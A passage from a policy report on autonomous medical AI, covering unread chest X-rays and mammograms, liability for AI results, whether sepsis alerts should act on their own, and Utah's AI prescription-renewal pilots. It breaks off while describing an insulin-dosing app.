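*Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs* found 35 clinically relevant findings that radiologists had overlooked in 25,104 X-rays, and it could count only those that its software flagged. Since radiologists also miss things, supporters of autonomous reporting can fairly ask why software should have to be perfect. But the severity of mistakes matters too, and in a second Danish study, AI's mistakes were on average more severe than radiologists'. Plesner told RSNA that this was probably because radiologists take the patient's situation into account and the AI doesn't. Plesner proposed requiring higher sensitivity from the software than from a radiologist. At a sensitivity of at least 98%, the tool in that study could still clear between 24.5% and 52.7% of the unremarkable X-rays, with fewer critical misses than the radiologists'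 reports.

LungIMPACT offers another reason to keep both readers. Of the 558 patients with lung cancer, 53 had an X-ray that the software classified as abnormal and the radiologist as normal, and 22 had the reverse. The software was not set up to clear only the safest X-rays, so autonomous reporting would not have missed all 22. The 53 patients waited a median of 106 days for a diagnosis, compared with 38 days for patients whose X-rays both readers classified as abnormal. Using software as an extra reader might help patients like these, whereas using it to clear normal X-rays would save time but not help them.

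Performance may also change when a hospital buys new scanners or starts screening a different age group. In September 2026, the Berlin company Vara announced the first European certification for software that reports a screening mammogram as normal with no radiologist reading it. Vara doesn't expect screening programmes to adopt autonomous reporting immediately. To detect changes in performance, it built a system that monitors scanner changes, cancer detection and recall rates at each site, and returns the site to full radiologist reading if these measures move outside set limits. This should catch a faulty scanner quickly, but if the software clears a mammogram that contains a cancer, the mistake may go unnoticed until the woman finds a lump or attends her next screening, perhaps two years later. A programme could shorten that delay by having radiologists read a random sample of the cleared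 mammograms.

### Who answers for a result nobody read

The developer of IDx-DR accepts liability for the system by contract, so the clinicians who use it are not liable. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* calls this "innovative but exceptional". The product would be hard to sell otherwise, because many primary care doctors don't feel able to judge a retinal photograph and would have little reason to accept blame for a result they couldn't check.

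A developer can keep a promise to pay only if it has enough assets or insurance, and an insurer has to be able to estimate the claims. Claims from eye screening are fairly easy to estimate because the trial measured the error rate, the authorisation limits who can take the test, and experts can use the stored photographs to check whether the software made a mistake. The most important reason is that few mistakes should lead to blindness.

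A rough calculation shows how much this last point affects the cost of claims. Among 819 people in the trial, the software missed one whose photographs showed sight-threatening disease, or about 120 per 100,000. If one in 100 of the people missed lost their sight before the next test and received $1 million, claims would cost about $12 per test. For chest X-rays, the NHS rate of one significant miss in 400 gives 250 per 100,000 cleared X-rays. A missed lung cancer can become untreatable within months, so if one in ten of these misses led to a $1 million payment, claims would cost $250 per cleared X-ray. The payment amounts and the shares of misses that lead to payment are invented, and one missed eye patient is a very uncertain basis for a rate. Even so, a developer could plausibly absorb $12 per eye test in its price, but not $250 per X-ray.

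Even in MASAI's AI group, 82 women developed interval cancers, some of which no reader could have seen on the mammogram. A developer that accepted liability for autonomous normal results would therefore face claims from women whose mammograms it had read correctly, and courts would have to decide which cancers had been visible. The developer might agree to pay only when independent radiologists, shown the woman's mammogram among many others, would have recalled her. Physicians now want developers of autonomous AI to accept liability more widely, as discussed in a later section.

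Even in eye screening, the developer's promise should not excuse the clinic from its own duties. If the software flags a patient and the clinic never sends the referral, the clinic should answer for the delay. It should also answer for using the test on someone outside the authorised group. When software only decides the order in which scans are read or how many readers each one gets, the hospital or screening programme should answer for the cut-off, as with a triage threshold. The single radiologist who reads a low-scoring mammogram is responsible for reading it carefully, but did not choose to work without a second reader.

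## When can an alert act instead of notifying someone?

Many hospitals run software that continuously recalculates each patient's risk and raises an alert when the risk passes a threshold. Most of these alerts are false, but they are accurate enough for the software to send a nurse to the bedside and to call for more help if nobody goes. The software could also order a blood test, subject to some conditions, but the alerts are not accurate enough for it to start treatment. The best-studied alerts are for sepsis, a reaction to infection in which the patient's organs begin to fail.

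### What each step does to the false alarms

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients, 2% of them have sepsis, and the software has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. It raises an alert for 16 of the 20 patients with sepsis and misses four. It also raises a false alarm for 98 (10%) of the 980 patients without sepsis. Only 16 of the 114 alerts are correct, so the positive predictive value is 14%. It is this low despite the high specificity because patients without sepsis outnumber those with it by 49 to one.

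The harm from the 98 false alarms depends on what the hospital sets the alert to trigger. The times below are illustrative. A rapid-response team goes to patients outside intensive care whose condition is getting worse.

| What the alert does | Type of decision | What happens to the 98 patients without sepsis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Puts a flag in the record | AI-assisted | Nothing, unless a doctor reacts to the flag |
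| Pages a nurse | AI-assisted | A nurse checks them all, which takes about eight hours at five minutes each |
| Calls the rapid-response team | AI-initiated | Three people spend 20 minutes with each patient, or 98 staff hours, and may be busy when someone else collapses |
| Orders a blood test | AI-initiated | A nurse draws blood from each patient, and some get misleading results that lead to more tests or to antibiotics |
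| Starts treatment | AI-initiated | Each patient gets unnecessary antibiotics and intravenous fluids, and a few have a serious reaction |

There are about six false alarms for every correct alert. An action is therefore worthwhile only if it helps a patient with sepsis more than six times as much as it harms a patient without sepsis. A nurse's visit easily meets that condition because it does almost no harm, but treatment may not. In Managed Healthcare Executive's *Agentic AI may take humans out of the loop* (2026), an interviewee named Snowdon described a sepsis algorithm that might recommend giving a patient with kidney failure fluids and an antibiotic that would kill the patient.

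A check between two steps makes the next one safer. If the nurse keeps 15 of the 16 correct alerts and dismisses 80 of the 98 false ones, 33 patients remain and 15 of them have sepsis. The positive predictive value rises from 14% to 45%, but the nurse misses one more patient with sepsis. The hospital could instead set a stricter threshold for the more drastic actions. Epic, the record-system company, similarly said in 2021 that a higher threshold for its own sepsis model, with fewer false positives, would suit attending physicians and nurses, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

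Sepsis usually leaves time for a nurse to check the patient first, unlike a stroke that needs a clot-dissolving drug. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which each hour of delay in treating sepsis is associated with a 4% increase in mortality. If that increase is relative, a ten-minute check would raise a patient's risk of death from 10% to about 10.07%, but a three-hour wait for a busy nurse would raise it to more than 11%. It therefore makes sense for the software to page a nurse first, and to call the rapid-response team itself if nobody responds within, say, 15 minutes.

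### How accurate sepsis alerts are

Epic released its first sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Given one patient who developed sepsis and one who didn't, the model rated the first as riskier 63% of the time, compared with the 76% to 83% Epic had reported. The model raised an alert in 18% of stays and still missed 67% of the patients with sepsis.

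Many of the correct alerts were also useless, because staff were already treating the patient. Of the 6,971 stays with an alert, only 183 (about one in 38) involved a patient with sepsis who didn't get antibiotics in time. Only those 183 patients stood to gain from faster antibiotics, so this proportion matters more than the positive predictive value (12% in this study) for a hospital considering automatic treatment.

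In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which each hospital can train on its own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026). Given one patient with sepsis and one without, the new model scored the patient with sepsis higher 82% to 92% of the time, depending on the site. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, most of the patients it flagged still didn't have sepsis, but 13% to 26% did, a clear improvement on 7% to 14% for the old model.

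Dutta and colleagues ran the same version in the Mass General Brigham hospitals without showing its scores to clinicians. At one threshold, it caught 82.4% of sepsis cases and raised false alarms for 19.3% of other patients, and 11.4% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. The 10% false alarm rate in the worked example is therefore optimistic.

Epic's model recalculates its score every 15 minutes, so one patient can set it off many times. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, found a positive predictive value of 14.5% when they counted each patient once, but only 4% when they counted every score. A flag can stay in the record, but software that places orders needs a rule against repeating them. Wong and colleagues simulated silencing further alerts for eight hours after the first, which greatly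 reduced the number of alerts but didn't make them more accurate. Silencing also carries a risk, because a patient who develops sepsis two hours after a false alarm would get no new alert until the eight hours were up.

### Whether the alerts save lives

Three programmes have reported fewer deaths, and in all three a clinician assessed the alert before treatment.

Clinicians confirm or dismiss alerts from TREWS, a sepsis system. After adjustment, patients were 18.7% less likely to die in hospital when clinicians confirmed the alert within three hours than when they didn't. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (2026), a systematic review, rates this comparison at serious risk of bias. Staff may respond faster when patients are more obviously ill or when more nurses are on shift, and both could also affect survival.

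**COMPOSER**, a sepsis model, alerts a nurse, who decides whether to call a doctor. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) compared outcomes for 6,217 patients with sepsis at two San Diego emergency departments before and after the model's launch. After the launch, 9.5% died in hospital, compared with the 11.4% that a statistical model predicted without the alerts. But the death rate before the launch was 10.3%, so more than half of the estimated benefit depends on the prediction that deaths would otherwise have risen. Such a rise is plausible, since the alerts ran from December to April and the prediction allowed for the season. Only one of the two departments had a significant fall in deaths. The researchers didn't measure harm to patients without sepsis, such as unnecessary antibiotics.

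Kaiser Permanente, a large American health system, uses a program called **Advance Alert Monitor** to look for ward patients who are getting worse for any reason. Nurses at another site review each alert before contacting the hospital. *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar, Liu and colleagues, 2020) found that patients were 16% less likely to die within 30 days of an alert than comparable patients at hospitals that had not yet started the program. The hospitals didn't start in random order, so other improvements may explain part of the difference.

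These studies support alerts that a clinician filters. A hospital can't use them to predict what would happen if the software ordered antibiotics for everyone it flagged. It can't use the 2026 tests of Epic's new model for this either, because they measured accuracy and not deaths.

Kidney alerts show that a plausible alert may not help. Acute kidney injury, a sudden fall in the kidneys' ability to filter blood, causes no symptoms, and doctors often miss it. In *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury*, Wilson, Martin and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 6,030 patients at six hospitals in Connecticut and Rhode Island to usual care with or without a pop-up alert. The alert offered a set of orders for tests, and the researchers left out intravenous fluids to keep the risk low.

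Within 14 days, 21.3% of patients in the alert group and 20.9% in the usual-care group had died, needed dialysis or lost more kidney function. At the two non-teaching hospitals, however, 59 patients (15.6%) died in the alert group and 33 (8.6%) in the usual-care group. The death rate at these hospitals had also been 8.6% in the two years before the trial. Doctors in the alert group ordered fluids slightly more often, even though the alert didn't offer them, but further analysis didn't find that the fluids or the number of other alerts staff received explained the deaths.

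The result could still be due to chance. The researchers had planned to compare the six hospitals, but they grouped them into teaching and non-teaching only after seeing the data, and they call the finding hypothesis-generating. It is still worrying, because an ethics board had waived patients' consent on the ground that a pop-up was very unlikely to harm anyone.

*Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury*, a later meta-analysis, found that these alerts probably don't reduce deaths much but do lead to more dialysis. NHS England has required laboratory systems to produce them since 2015. *Care Bundle for Acute Kidney Injury in Cardiac Patients* describes a British trial in which hospitals started at different times. Patients went home sooner but were no less likely to die within 30 days.

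The kidney studies also suggest that the published sepsis results may be too favourable. *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults* lists ten earlier non-randomised trials, seven of which reported better patient outcomes. The three randomised trials it lists were less favourable, and some found signs of harm. If sepsis research follows the same pattern, the true benefits of TREWS, COMPOSER and Kaiser's program are smaller than reported. Some benefit may remain, though, because doctors can treat sepsis with antibiotics but have no proven treatment for most acute kidney injury.

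### Alert fatigue

Staff who get six false alarms for every correct alert soon stop paying attention. Wilson and colleagues describe alert fatigue as a tendency to disregard even important alerts because there are so many. Their software generated 226,316 alerts for 6,030 patients, or about 38 each, although the half generated for usual-care patients were silent.

A hospital can reduce alert fatigue by changing who gets the false alarms. Kaiser Permanente (2020) says its off-site nurses spare bedside staff unnecessary interruptions. Those nurses still spend time on false alarms, but they have no patients waiting at the bedside.

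COMPOSER's designers tried to reduce false alarms. When a patient's data look unlike anything in the training set, the software marks the case "indeterminate" instead of raising an alert (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"*, 2021). In San Diego, each nurse got fewer than two alerts a month. Nurses closed only 5.9% of alerts without responding, and for more than half, they said they would notify a doctor immediately. A newer version adds a language model that works through 19 possible diagnoses when the risk score is uncertain, including conditions that resemble sepsis, such as worsening heart failure (*Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system*, 2025).

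When nurses worn out by false alarms ignore alerts, a hospital may be tempted to let software act on the alerts instead. The software wouldn't get tired and overlook an alert, but it would also act on false alarms that nurses would have ignored, leading to blood tests or antibiotics.

### How treatment distorts the data

Once staff act on alerts, it becomes harder to tell whether the alerts were right. Researchers usually can't examine every patient, so they use records to count sepsis cases. Under a common definition, a patient had sepsis if staff took a culture (a test for infection) and gave at least two doses of antibiotics, and the patient's organ function worsened around the same time.

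Suppose that 20 of the 98 patients with false alarms had worsening organ function for a reason other than sepsis, such as heart failure. If the alerts led doctors to take cultures and give antibiotics, these 20 patients would meet the definition of sepsis. An analyst would count 36 correct alerts instead of 16, and the positive predictive value would seem to be 32% instead of 14%.

Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated their results. They found that recorded sepsis rates didn't change when hospitals switched to Epic's new model, which is somewhat reassuring. But the old model was already sending alerts at all four health systems, so it could have inflated the earlier rates too. Automatic orders would make the problem much worse, because every alert would trigger the orders for cultures and antibiotics that fulfil most of the definition of sepsis.

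Successful treatment can distort the data in the opposite direction. If a model predicts death or transfer to intensive care, its alert may bring a doctor who prevents both, and the alert then looks false in the record. A model retrained on such records would learn that patients with these warning signs do well, and might stop raising alerts for them.

The first Epic model had a related flaw. Its developers defined the onset of sepsis as the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics, so the model learned to predict what clinicians had already noticed. Karandeep Singh, who helped test the model, pointed out in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that clinicians miss sepsis. The new model may also benefit from clinicians' suspicions. When Dutta and colleagues used only scores from before a doctor ordered a lactate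 test (a blood test doctors often use when they suspect sepsis), the share of correctly ranked pairs fell from 89% to 75%.

Running the software silently before launch, as Dutta and colleagues did, avoids most of these problems. After launch, it is best to withhold the alert from a random sample of patients, which the kidney trial did with an ordinary record system. Hospitals that believe their alerts save lives will resist this. Wong and colleagues couldn't test the old and new models silently because the four health systems depended on the alerts for patient care. An easier option is to have doctors review a sample of records without knowing which patients had alerts. The doctors can correct the diagnoses but can't tell how treated patients would have done without treatment.

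### How far standing orders are a precedent

Standing orders already let nurses act without asking a doctor about each patient. An emergency department, for example, might let nurses draw blood for a lactate test when a patient has a fever and a fast heart rate. In many hospitals, any nurse who is worried about a patient can call the rapid-response team.

Hospitals have long accepted tests that no physician approved individually, so the lack of that approval is no objection to automatic orders. The analogy also suggests introducing automatic orders with a written list of criteria and exclusions, a named person who approved the list, and a date for reviewing it.

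The analogy is weaker when it comes to assessing the patient, because software applies the rule to whatever is in the record. A nurse can see that someone's heart is racing because they have just climbed the stairs, or learn from the family that a dying patient wants no more needles. If the standing order doesn't suit the patient, the nurse can decline to follow it and call a doctor.

A risk score is also a poor substitute for written criteria such as a temperature of 39°C, which anyone can check. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Epic's new model needed a threshold of 14 at one health system and 37 at another, so the same score means different things in different places. A committee that writes "draw blood if the score exceeds 30" has to find out what 30 means in its own hospital, and check again after each retraining.

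A hospital can keep most of the benefit of letting an alert act by combining the alert with a standing order. The software raises the alert, and the standing order allows the nurse to draw blood after looking at the patient and checking the exclusions. No doctor has to approve the test, so little time is lost, and the decision remains AI-assisted because the nurse can refuse.

If the software orders a blood test itself, the person who draws the blood could still stop a wrong test, but they have little reason to question an order they think came from a doctor. The order should therefore state that software placed it and why. Antibiotics and fluids need more than this, because the nurse who hangs the bag would be the last check on a decision that no doctor had made. A doctor or another clinician licensed to prescribe should confirm treatment orders after someone has examined the patient.

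### Who answers for a missed, ignored or false alert

**A missed alert.** In the worked example, the software misses four of the 20 patients with sepsis. As with a triage threshold, the hospital should answer for that number. It should also make sure staff don't assume that a patient without an alert is fine. The danger is greatest when the software can't give a reliable score. Epic advises hospitals to disregard the new model's scores in the first hour if there is no blood count yet. At the University of Michigan, 30% of the patients with sepsis met the criteria within that hour and before a blood count. Nurses and doctors remain responsible for recognising sepsis themselves, but only if the hospital has told them about gaps like this one.

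The developer shares the blame if it overstated the software's accuracy. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* found that several of Epic's prediction tools performed worse in hospitals than the company had reported. That doesn't excuse hospitals that never check how well the tools perform. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, more than 100 organisations still used Epic's original sepsis model, according to Wong and colleagues. A hospital that keeps using the model after that study should be able to explain why.

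If a nurse responds to an infection alert by examining the patient, reasonably decides there is no infection and turns out to be wrong, the nurse has made an ordinary error of judgement. Closing the alert without checking the patient is worse. But if the nurse has closed 30 alerts that week and nearly all were false, the hospital should be held responsible too, because it could have raised the threshold or sent the alerts to someone with time to check them.

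Punishing staff for every ignored alert would also harm patients. Wilson and colleagues suggest that fear of legal trouble might lead doctors to act on alerts unnecessarily. Under that pressure, a doctor would give antibiotics to many of the 98 patients with false alarms. A fairer rule would require a response within a fixed time and accept "I examined the patient and disagree" as a complete response.

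When software acts automatically on a false alert, no clinician has made the decision, so the hospital should answer for it, through whoever approved the rule. The order should not carry the name of the doctor on duty, who may have been asleep. If the hospital set the software to exclude patients with kidney failure and it ordered fluids for one of them anyway, the developer should answer. If nobody thought of that exclusion, the hospital should answer, along with the developer if it knew of the risk and didn't warn its customers. As Agler notes, time-critical software of this kind counts as a medical device, so the developer also has duties to the FDA.

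Harm from false alerts is easy to overlook. A patient without sepsis who gets antibiotics and goes home looks like a success, and may even be counted as a sepsis survivor. If a hospital adds AI-related categories to its incident reports, as AHRQ suggests, those categories should cover unnecessary treatment after a false alert, even when the patient recovers.

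## Can AI renew a prescription or change a dose?

Renewing a prescription is easier to hand over to AI than starting treatment, because a clinician has already chosen the drug and the patient has already taken it. In January 2026 Utah launched the first state-approved American programme in which AI takes part in renewals, using software from Doctronic. The agreement would eventually let the software renew prescriptions by itself, but seven months after the launch doctors were still approving every one. Early results suggest that the software is cautious and that most of its disagreements with doctors are minor. But they reveal little about mistakes made because neither the software nor the doctor has the patient's full medical record. Some insulin software already operates with less supervision. UpDoc, which the FDA has cleared, changes a patient's dose without a clinician approving each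 change, but only within limits the clinician has set.

### What Doctronic's software may do

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can waive a state rule for one company for a limited time if the agency that enforces the rule agrees. The office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite the word "draft", allows Doctronic's software to renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. The software may not start a patient on a drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance (a drug the law restricts more tightly because people may abuse it).

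A renewal works like this:

1. The patient creates an account, proves their identity and uploads a photograph of the pill bottle or an old label.
2. The software reads the drug and dose from the photograph, then checks Surescripts, a network that holds prescription records, for anything more recent.
3. It asks what the drug is for, whether it is working, and about side effects, allergies, other drugs, new illnesses and recent blood tests.
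4. If clinical guidelines support a renewal, the software approves it for the patient's pharmacy. Otherwise it passes the case to a doctor licensed in Utah.

The patient pays a $4 fee, according to Healthesystems' *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Pilot* (2026).

The agreement lists about 190 drugs, ranging from vitamins and allergy tablets to antidepressants, birth control pills and the blood thinner apixaban. Matt Pavelle, one of Doctronic's two chief executives, told Fierce Healthcare that the company left out all injectable drugs for safety but hopes to add some diabetes drugs later (*Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*).

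The software must escalate a case if Surescripts has a newer prescription with a different dose, if the patient's information conflicts, if the patient may be having complications from the drug, or if anything falls outside the guidelines. Patients can ask for a doctor at any point. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from AI and can send it to a Doctronic doctor if they are worried. After a limited number of renewals, the patient has to see a clinician in person or by video.

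### Three phases of review

The agreement reduces human review in stages:

| Phase | Patients | What doctors check | Type of decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One | The first 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy | AI-assisted |
| Two | The next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards | AI-initiated |
| Three | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month, and escalated cases every quarter | AI-initiated, and fully autonomous when no doctor checks |

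The state has since made phase two harder to reach. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of drugs now moves to phase two separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group, and the office must approve each move. This change is sensible because, under the old rule, the software could have qualified to renew blood thinners it had hardly ever handled, after 250 patients who mostly took common blood pressure tablets. If the groups match the classes in the drug list, of which there are at least nine, moving them all to phase two would take at least 2,250 prescriptions. A later section covers what can be concluded from 250 cases.

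Perrone (2026) reported in July, in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, that Doctronic expected to move to fully automated refills soon. Fierce Healthcare found that the pilot was still in phase one seven months after its launch. The agreement's first term ended in October 2026, and the state must decide whether to extend it.

During those seven months, a doctor had to approve every renewal before it reached a pharmacy, so under this report's definitions Doctronic had not yet initiated any prescriptions. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) had nevertheless called it the first AI to "legally prescribe routine refills".

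### The first results

In May 2026 the state published a data sheet on the pilot's first five months. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a doctor, as both Fierce Healthcare and TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* report. For every 1,000 requests, the percentages work out roughly as follows:

- The software recommended 720 renewals. The first doctor agreed with 655 of them and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, for the other 65.
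- A second doctor looked at those 65 and considered about 43 of them appropriate. Neither doctor was satisfied with the remaining 22.
- The software escalated 280 requests. Doctors thought it was right to escalate 193 of them and overly cautious about 87.

The agreement rate is therefore 91% if only the first doctor's opinion counts and 97% if either doctor's approval is enough. The 91% is the better figure because the second doctor saw only the cases the first had objected to, so the second review could raise the rate but not lower it. A second doctor who also read the 655 approvals might have objected to some of them.

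The doctors who reviewed the cases worked for Doctronic, and Fierce Healthcare describes the sample as small. They judged each renewal on the information the software had gathered, so the review tested whether the software reasoned well from the patient's answers, but not whether it asked the right questions or whether the patient knew the answers.

Most of the disagreements seem to have been mild. About three months into the pilot, Doctronic had rated every reported disagreement "minor-to-moderate risk" or lower on a published risk scale, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. An outside team that tried to misuse the software found potential vulnerabilities, but the office concluded that the safeguards made harm to typical users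 much less likely.

The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's Medical Licensing Board, also reports that doctors agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. This is encouraging, but two doctors can disagree because one of them is careless. The slides announce an independent evaluation and outside checks of the figures that Doctronic reports. The evaluators could learn most from the full medical records for a random sample of renewals, including those that both the software and the doctor approved.

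In the earlier break-even example, prior review was worthwhile if the software got more than 2.5% of blood pressure renewals wrong. If all 22 unresolved cases out of 720 were errors, the error rate would be 3%, and the review should stay. But a doctor who wants a newer blood test has not necessarily found a harmful renewal, and the break-even point is higher if the errors are mild. We therefore can't tell from the published figures whether prior review is worthwhile.

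The benefits are even less certain. The office cites published research linking about 125,000 American deaths a year to patients not taking their medicines as prescribed, and Pavelle attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting a prescription. Expired prescriptions cause only part of that difficulty, since Pavelle's examples also include patients who can't afford the drug. At three months, the office had anecdotes about convenience and help in several languages, but no robust evidence that patients missed fewer doses.

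Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's other chief executive, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more of the cases it now escalates to doctors. In its data sheet, the state office says it would welcome a less cautious system in the long term but isn't "rushing to see that happen". The state also says it writes its agreements so that companies gain nothing by escalating less. But a $4 fee pays for very little of a doctor's time, so Doctronic would probably save money by escalating fewer cases.

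### The missing medical record

The strongest objection to the pilot is that the software doesn't have access to the patient's blood tests, diagnoses or doctors' notes. It uses data from Surescripts, which lists the drugs that pharmacies have dispensed. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) calls the medical record "a clinical narrative" and the Surescripts data "a fill record".

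Suppose a patient takes metformin, a diabetes drug that can be dangerous when the kidneys fail. A hospital finds that the patient's kidneys are getting worse, but nobody explains this clearly. The bottle is genuine, Surescripts lists regular refills, and the patient feels well, so the software recommends renewal. The reviewing doctor has the same information and agrees, so the case counts as a success in the pilot. The reviewer's chance of catching this kind of error (d in the break-even test) is close to zero, whether the review comes before or after the renewal.

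The office replied that ordinary renewals are often no better informed. Doctors covering for a colleague may approve a queue of requests with little individual review, and telehealth companies renew drugs for patients whose records they don't have. Most states, including Utah, also let pharmacists dispense an emergency refill based only on the dispensing history when nobody can reach the prescriber.

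The memorandum acknowledges the limits of this comparison. An emergency doctor can examine the patient, and a local pharmacist may remember them. And the pilot targets chronic illness, where trends in blood tests and other measurements matter most.

The office considered three options: requiring Doctronic to obtain the patient's medical record or hold a free video visit before renewing any prescription, asking the company to encourage patients to accept one of these, or changing nothing. It recommended that the company encourage patients and record why any refuse. A strict rule might shut out people without a regular doctor, who make up about 22% of Utah adults by one estimate and may be the people the service would help most.

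The office's other argument is weaker. It maintains that the drug list already excludes the drugs for which a record matters most, including those that need routine laboratory monitoring. Yet the same memorandum goes on to propose laboratory checks for several drugs on the list:

- **Blood thinners and clopidogrel**, which also makes bleeding more likely. The software would ask about bleeding, falling into a doctor's hands any case with a worrying answer. The first renewal would last 30 days, a doctor would see the patient at about 90 days and then twice a year, and recent blood results would have to be on file.
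- **Prednisone and similar steroids.** The software could not repeat a short course. Patients on long-term prednisone would see a doctor at 60 days and every three months after that.
- **Chlorthalidone**, a blood pressure drug that can disturb the body's salts. The patient would need a blood test within 30 days of the first refill and a doctor's visit at 90 days.

The office also wanted to remove flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats. The state has since removed it, along with butalbital, a sedative in some headache tablets.

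Rules for individual drugs are better than one rule for everyone. A patient on a blood thinner needs a kidney test, but someone who wants an allergy tablet can do without a complete medical record. The memorandum mentions kidney tests as relevant to metformin, so the state could reasonably require a recent result for that drug too.

### Calls to stop the pilot

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which advises the state on licensing doctors, learned about the pilot only after it had started. In April 2026, 11 of its 14 members signed a letter asking the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They argued that every refill requires a fresh clinical judgement about the dose, side effects and interactions, and that patients who renew without that judgement may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

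The state refused the next day. In its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce pointed out that a doctor was still reviewing every renewal, that medical professionals had vetted the plan before launch, and that the state could change or cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks. The department also promised to involve the Board more.

This reply answers the case for stopping the pilot in April, but not the Board's main concern. Phase one is fairly safe because a doctor approves renewals beforehand, and phase two removes that approval. The Board may be asking too much of renewals in general, though, since according to the state, many human prescribers don't do the reassessment the Board describes.

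Other doctors have raised similar concerns. The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents 163,000 internal medicine doctors and students, urged the Board in June to press for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight. Bressman (2026), in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, called the state's approach "a flawed regulatory playbook". Bressman wants AI to meet common standards comparable to those for human doctors, but doesn't oppose AI prescribing. Utah is considering longer-term ways to license AI (covered in a later section).

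Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, worries about "scope creep", in which a company changes a system after approval without facing the same scrutiny again, according to TechTarget. The agreement bars Doctronic from services outside its written proposal, but the director of the AI office can amend that proposal in writing after consulting the licensing division. The state could address Mello's concern by requiring a new clinical review for every major change, including looser escalation rules.

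The state has improved its process since the dispute. It now has a working group with the Board, and independent clinicians review new proposals. Mello also sits on the state's health care AI advisory group.

### Whose name is on the prescription

Every prescription in the pilots carries the name and licence of a doctor the company employs. The AI office says this guarantees that a practitioner is accountable for each order. But the Doctronic agreement protects doctors from professional discipline for renewals in which they were only the named prescriber and had no direct contact with the patient. In phase three, the doctor named on most renewals would not have made the decision and would not face discipline for it.

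The agreement leaves patients' legal remedies intact, so they could still sue the doctor and the company. Doctronic says it has a first-of-its-kind malpractice policy for AI, according to Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026). Mello told Marketplace that courts haven't decided whether a company behind such software has the same responsibility as a doctor who signs a prescription.

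Doctronic's own terms of service, however, stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In its May memorandum, the AI office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals in the pilot. The state now forbids companies in the programme from broadly disclaiming medical liability and requires them to carry insurance that covers AI or to self-insure.

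A patient who sues also needs evidence. The agreement exempts the software from a telehealth rule about keeping medical records and giving patients access to them, but Doctronic must log each decision for review. It should give patients those logs on request, since they may be the only record of the software's questions and the patient's answers.

### Utah's other prescribing pilots

Legion Health's pilot covers renewals of psychiatric drugs, such as common antidepressants. The software can't renew benzodiazepines (a class of sedatives) or antipsychotics. It must hand the patient over to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, severe side effects or pregnancy, according to a fact sheet from the Utah Department of Commerce.

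Legion's phases resemble Doctronic's but have pass marks. Doctors must agree with the software more than 98% of the time in the first 250 requests, and more than 99% in the next 1,000. Doctronic's agreement lists how often doctors agree with the software as something to measure, but sets no minimum. Doctronic's figures of 91% and 97% are both below Legion's first pass mark.

Legion's pass mark may also be too strict for human doctors to meet if Utah's reviewers disagree with each other as often as they disagree with Doctronic's software. Disagreements may be rarer with Legion's narrower drug list. If they aren't, the state could set a strict limit on serious disagreements and a looser one on minor ones.

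A third company, August AI, also has a pilot for renewals. Two others go further by letting software assess patients and recommend treatment. Nolla Health's software may diagnose mild acne and treat it with approved creams and other skin products, while Expect Fitness offers physical therapy exercises. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the health systems Intermountain and University of Utah Health have signed on to the experiment. The state's slides mention about 40 more proposals.

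### Adjusting insulin within a doctor's plan

Insulin is riskier than most drugs on Doctronic's list. The right dose also changes, so a patient may need many small adjustments. UpDoc makes them for adults with type 2 diabetes. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* describes three parts:

- **The clinician's plan.** Through a web portal, the clinician chooses the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the target blood sugar and the rule for changing the dose. The clinician also sets instructions for low or high blood sugar.
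- **The conversation.** The patient reports blood sugar, meals, symptoms and missed doses by voice or text. The app can also take readings directly from a glucose meter or sensor.
- **The calculation.** Separate software applies the clinician's rule. It is deterministic, which means that the same readings and plan always give the same dose.

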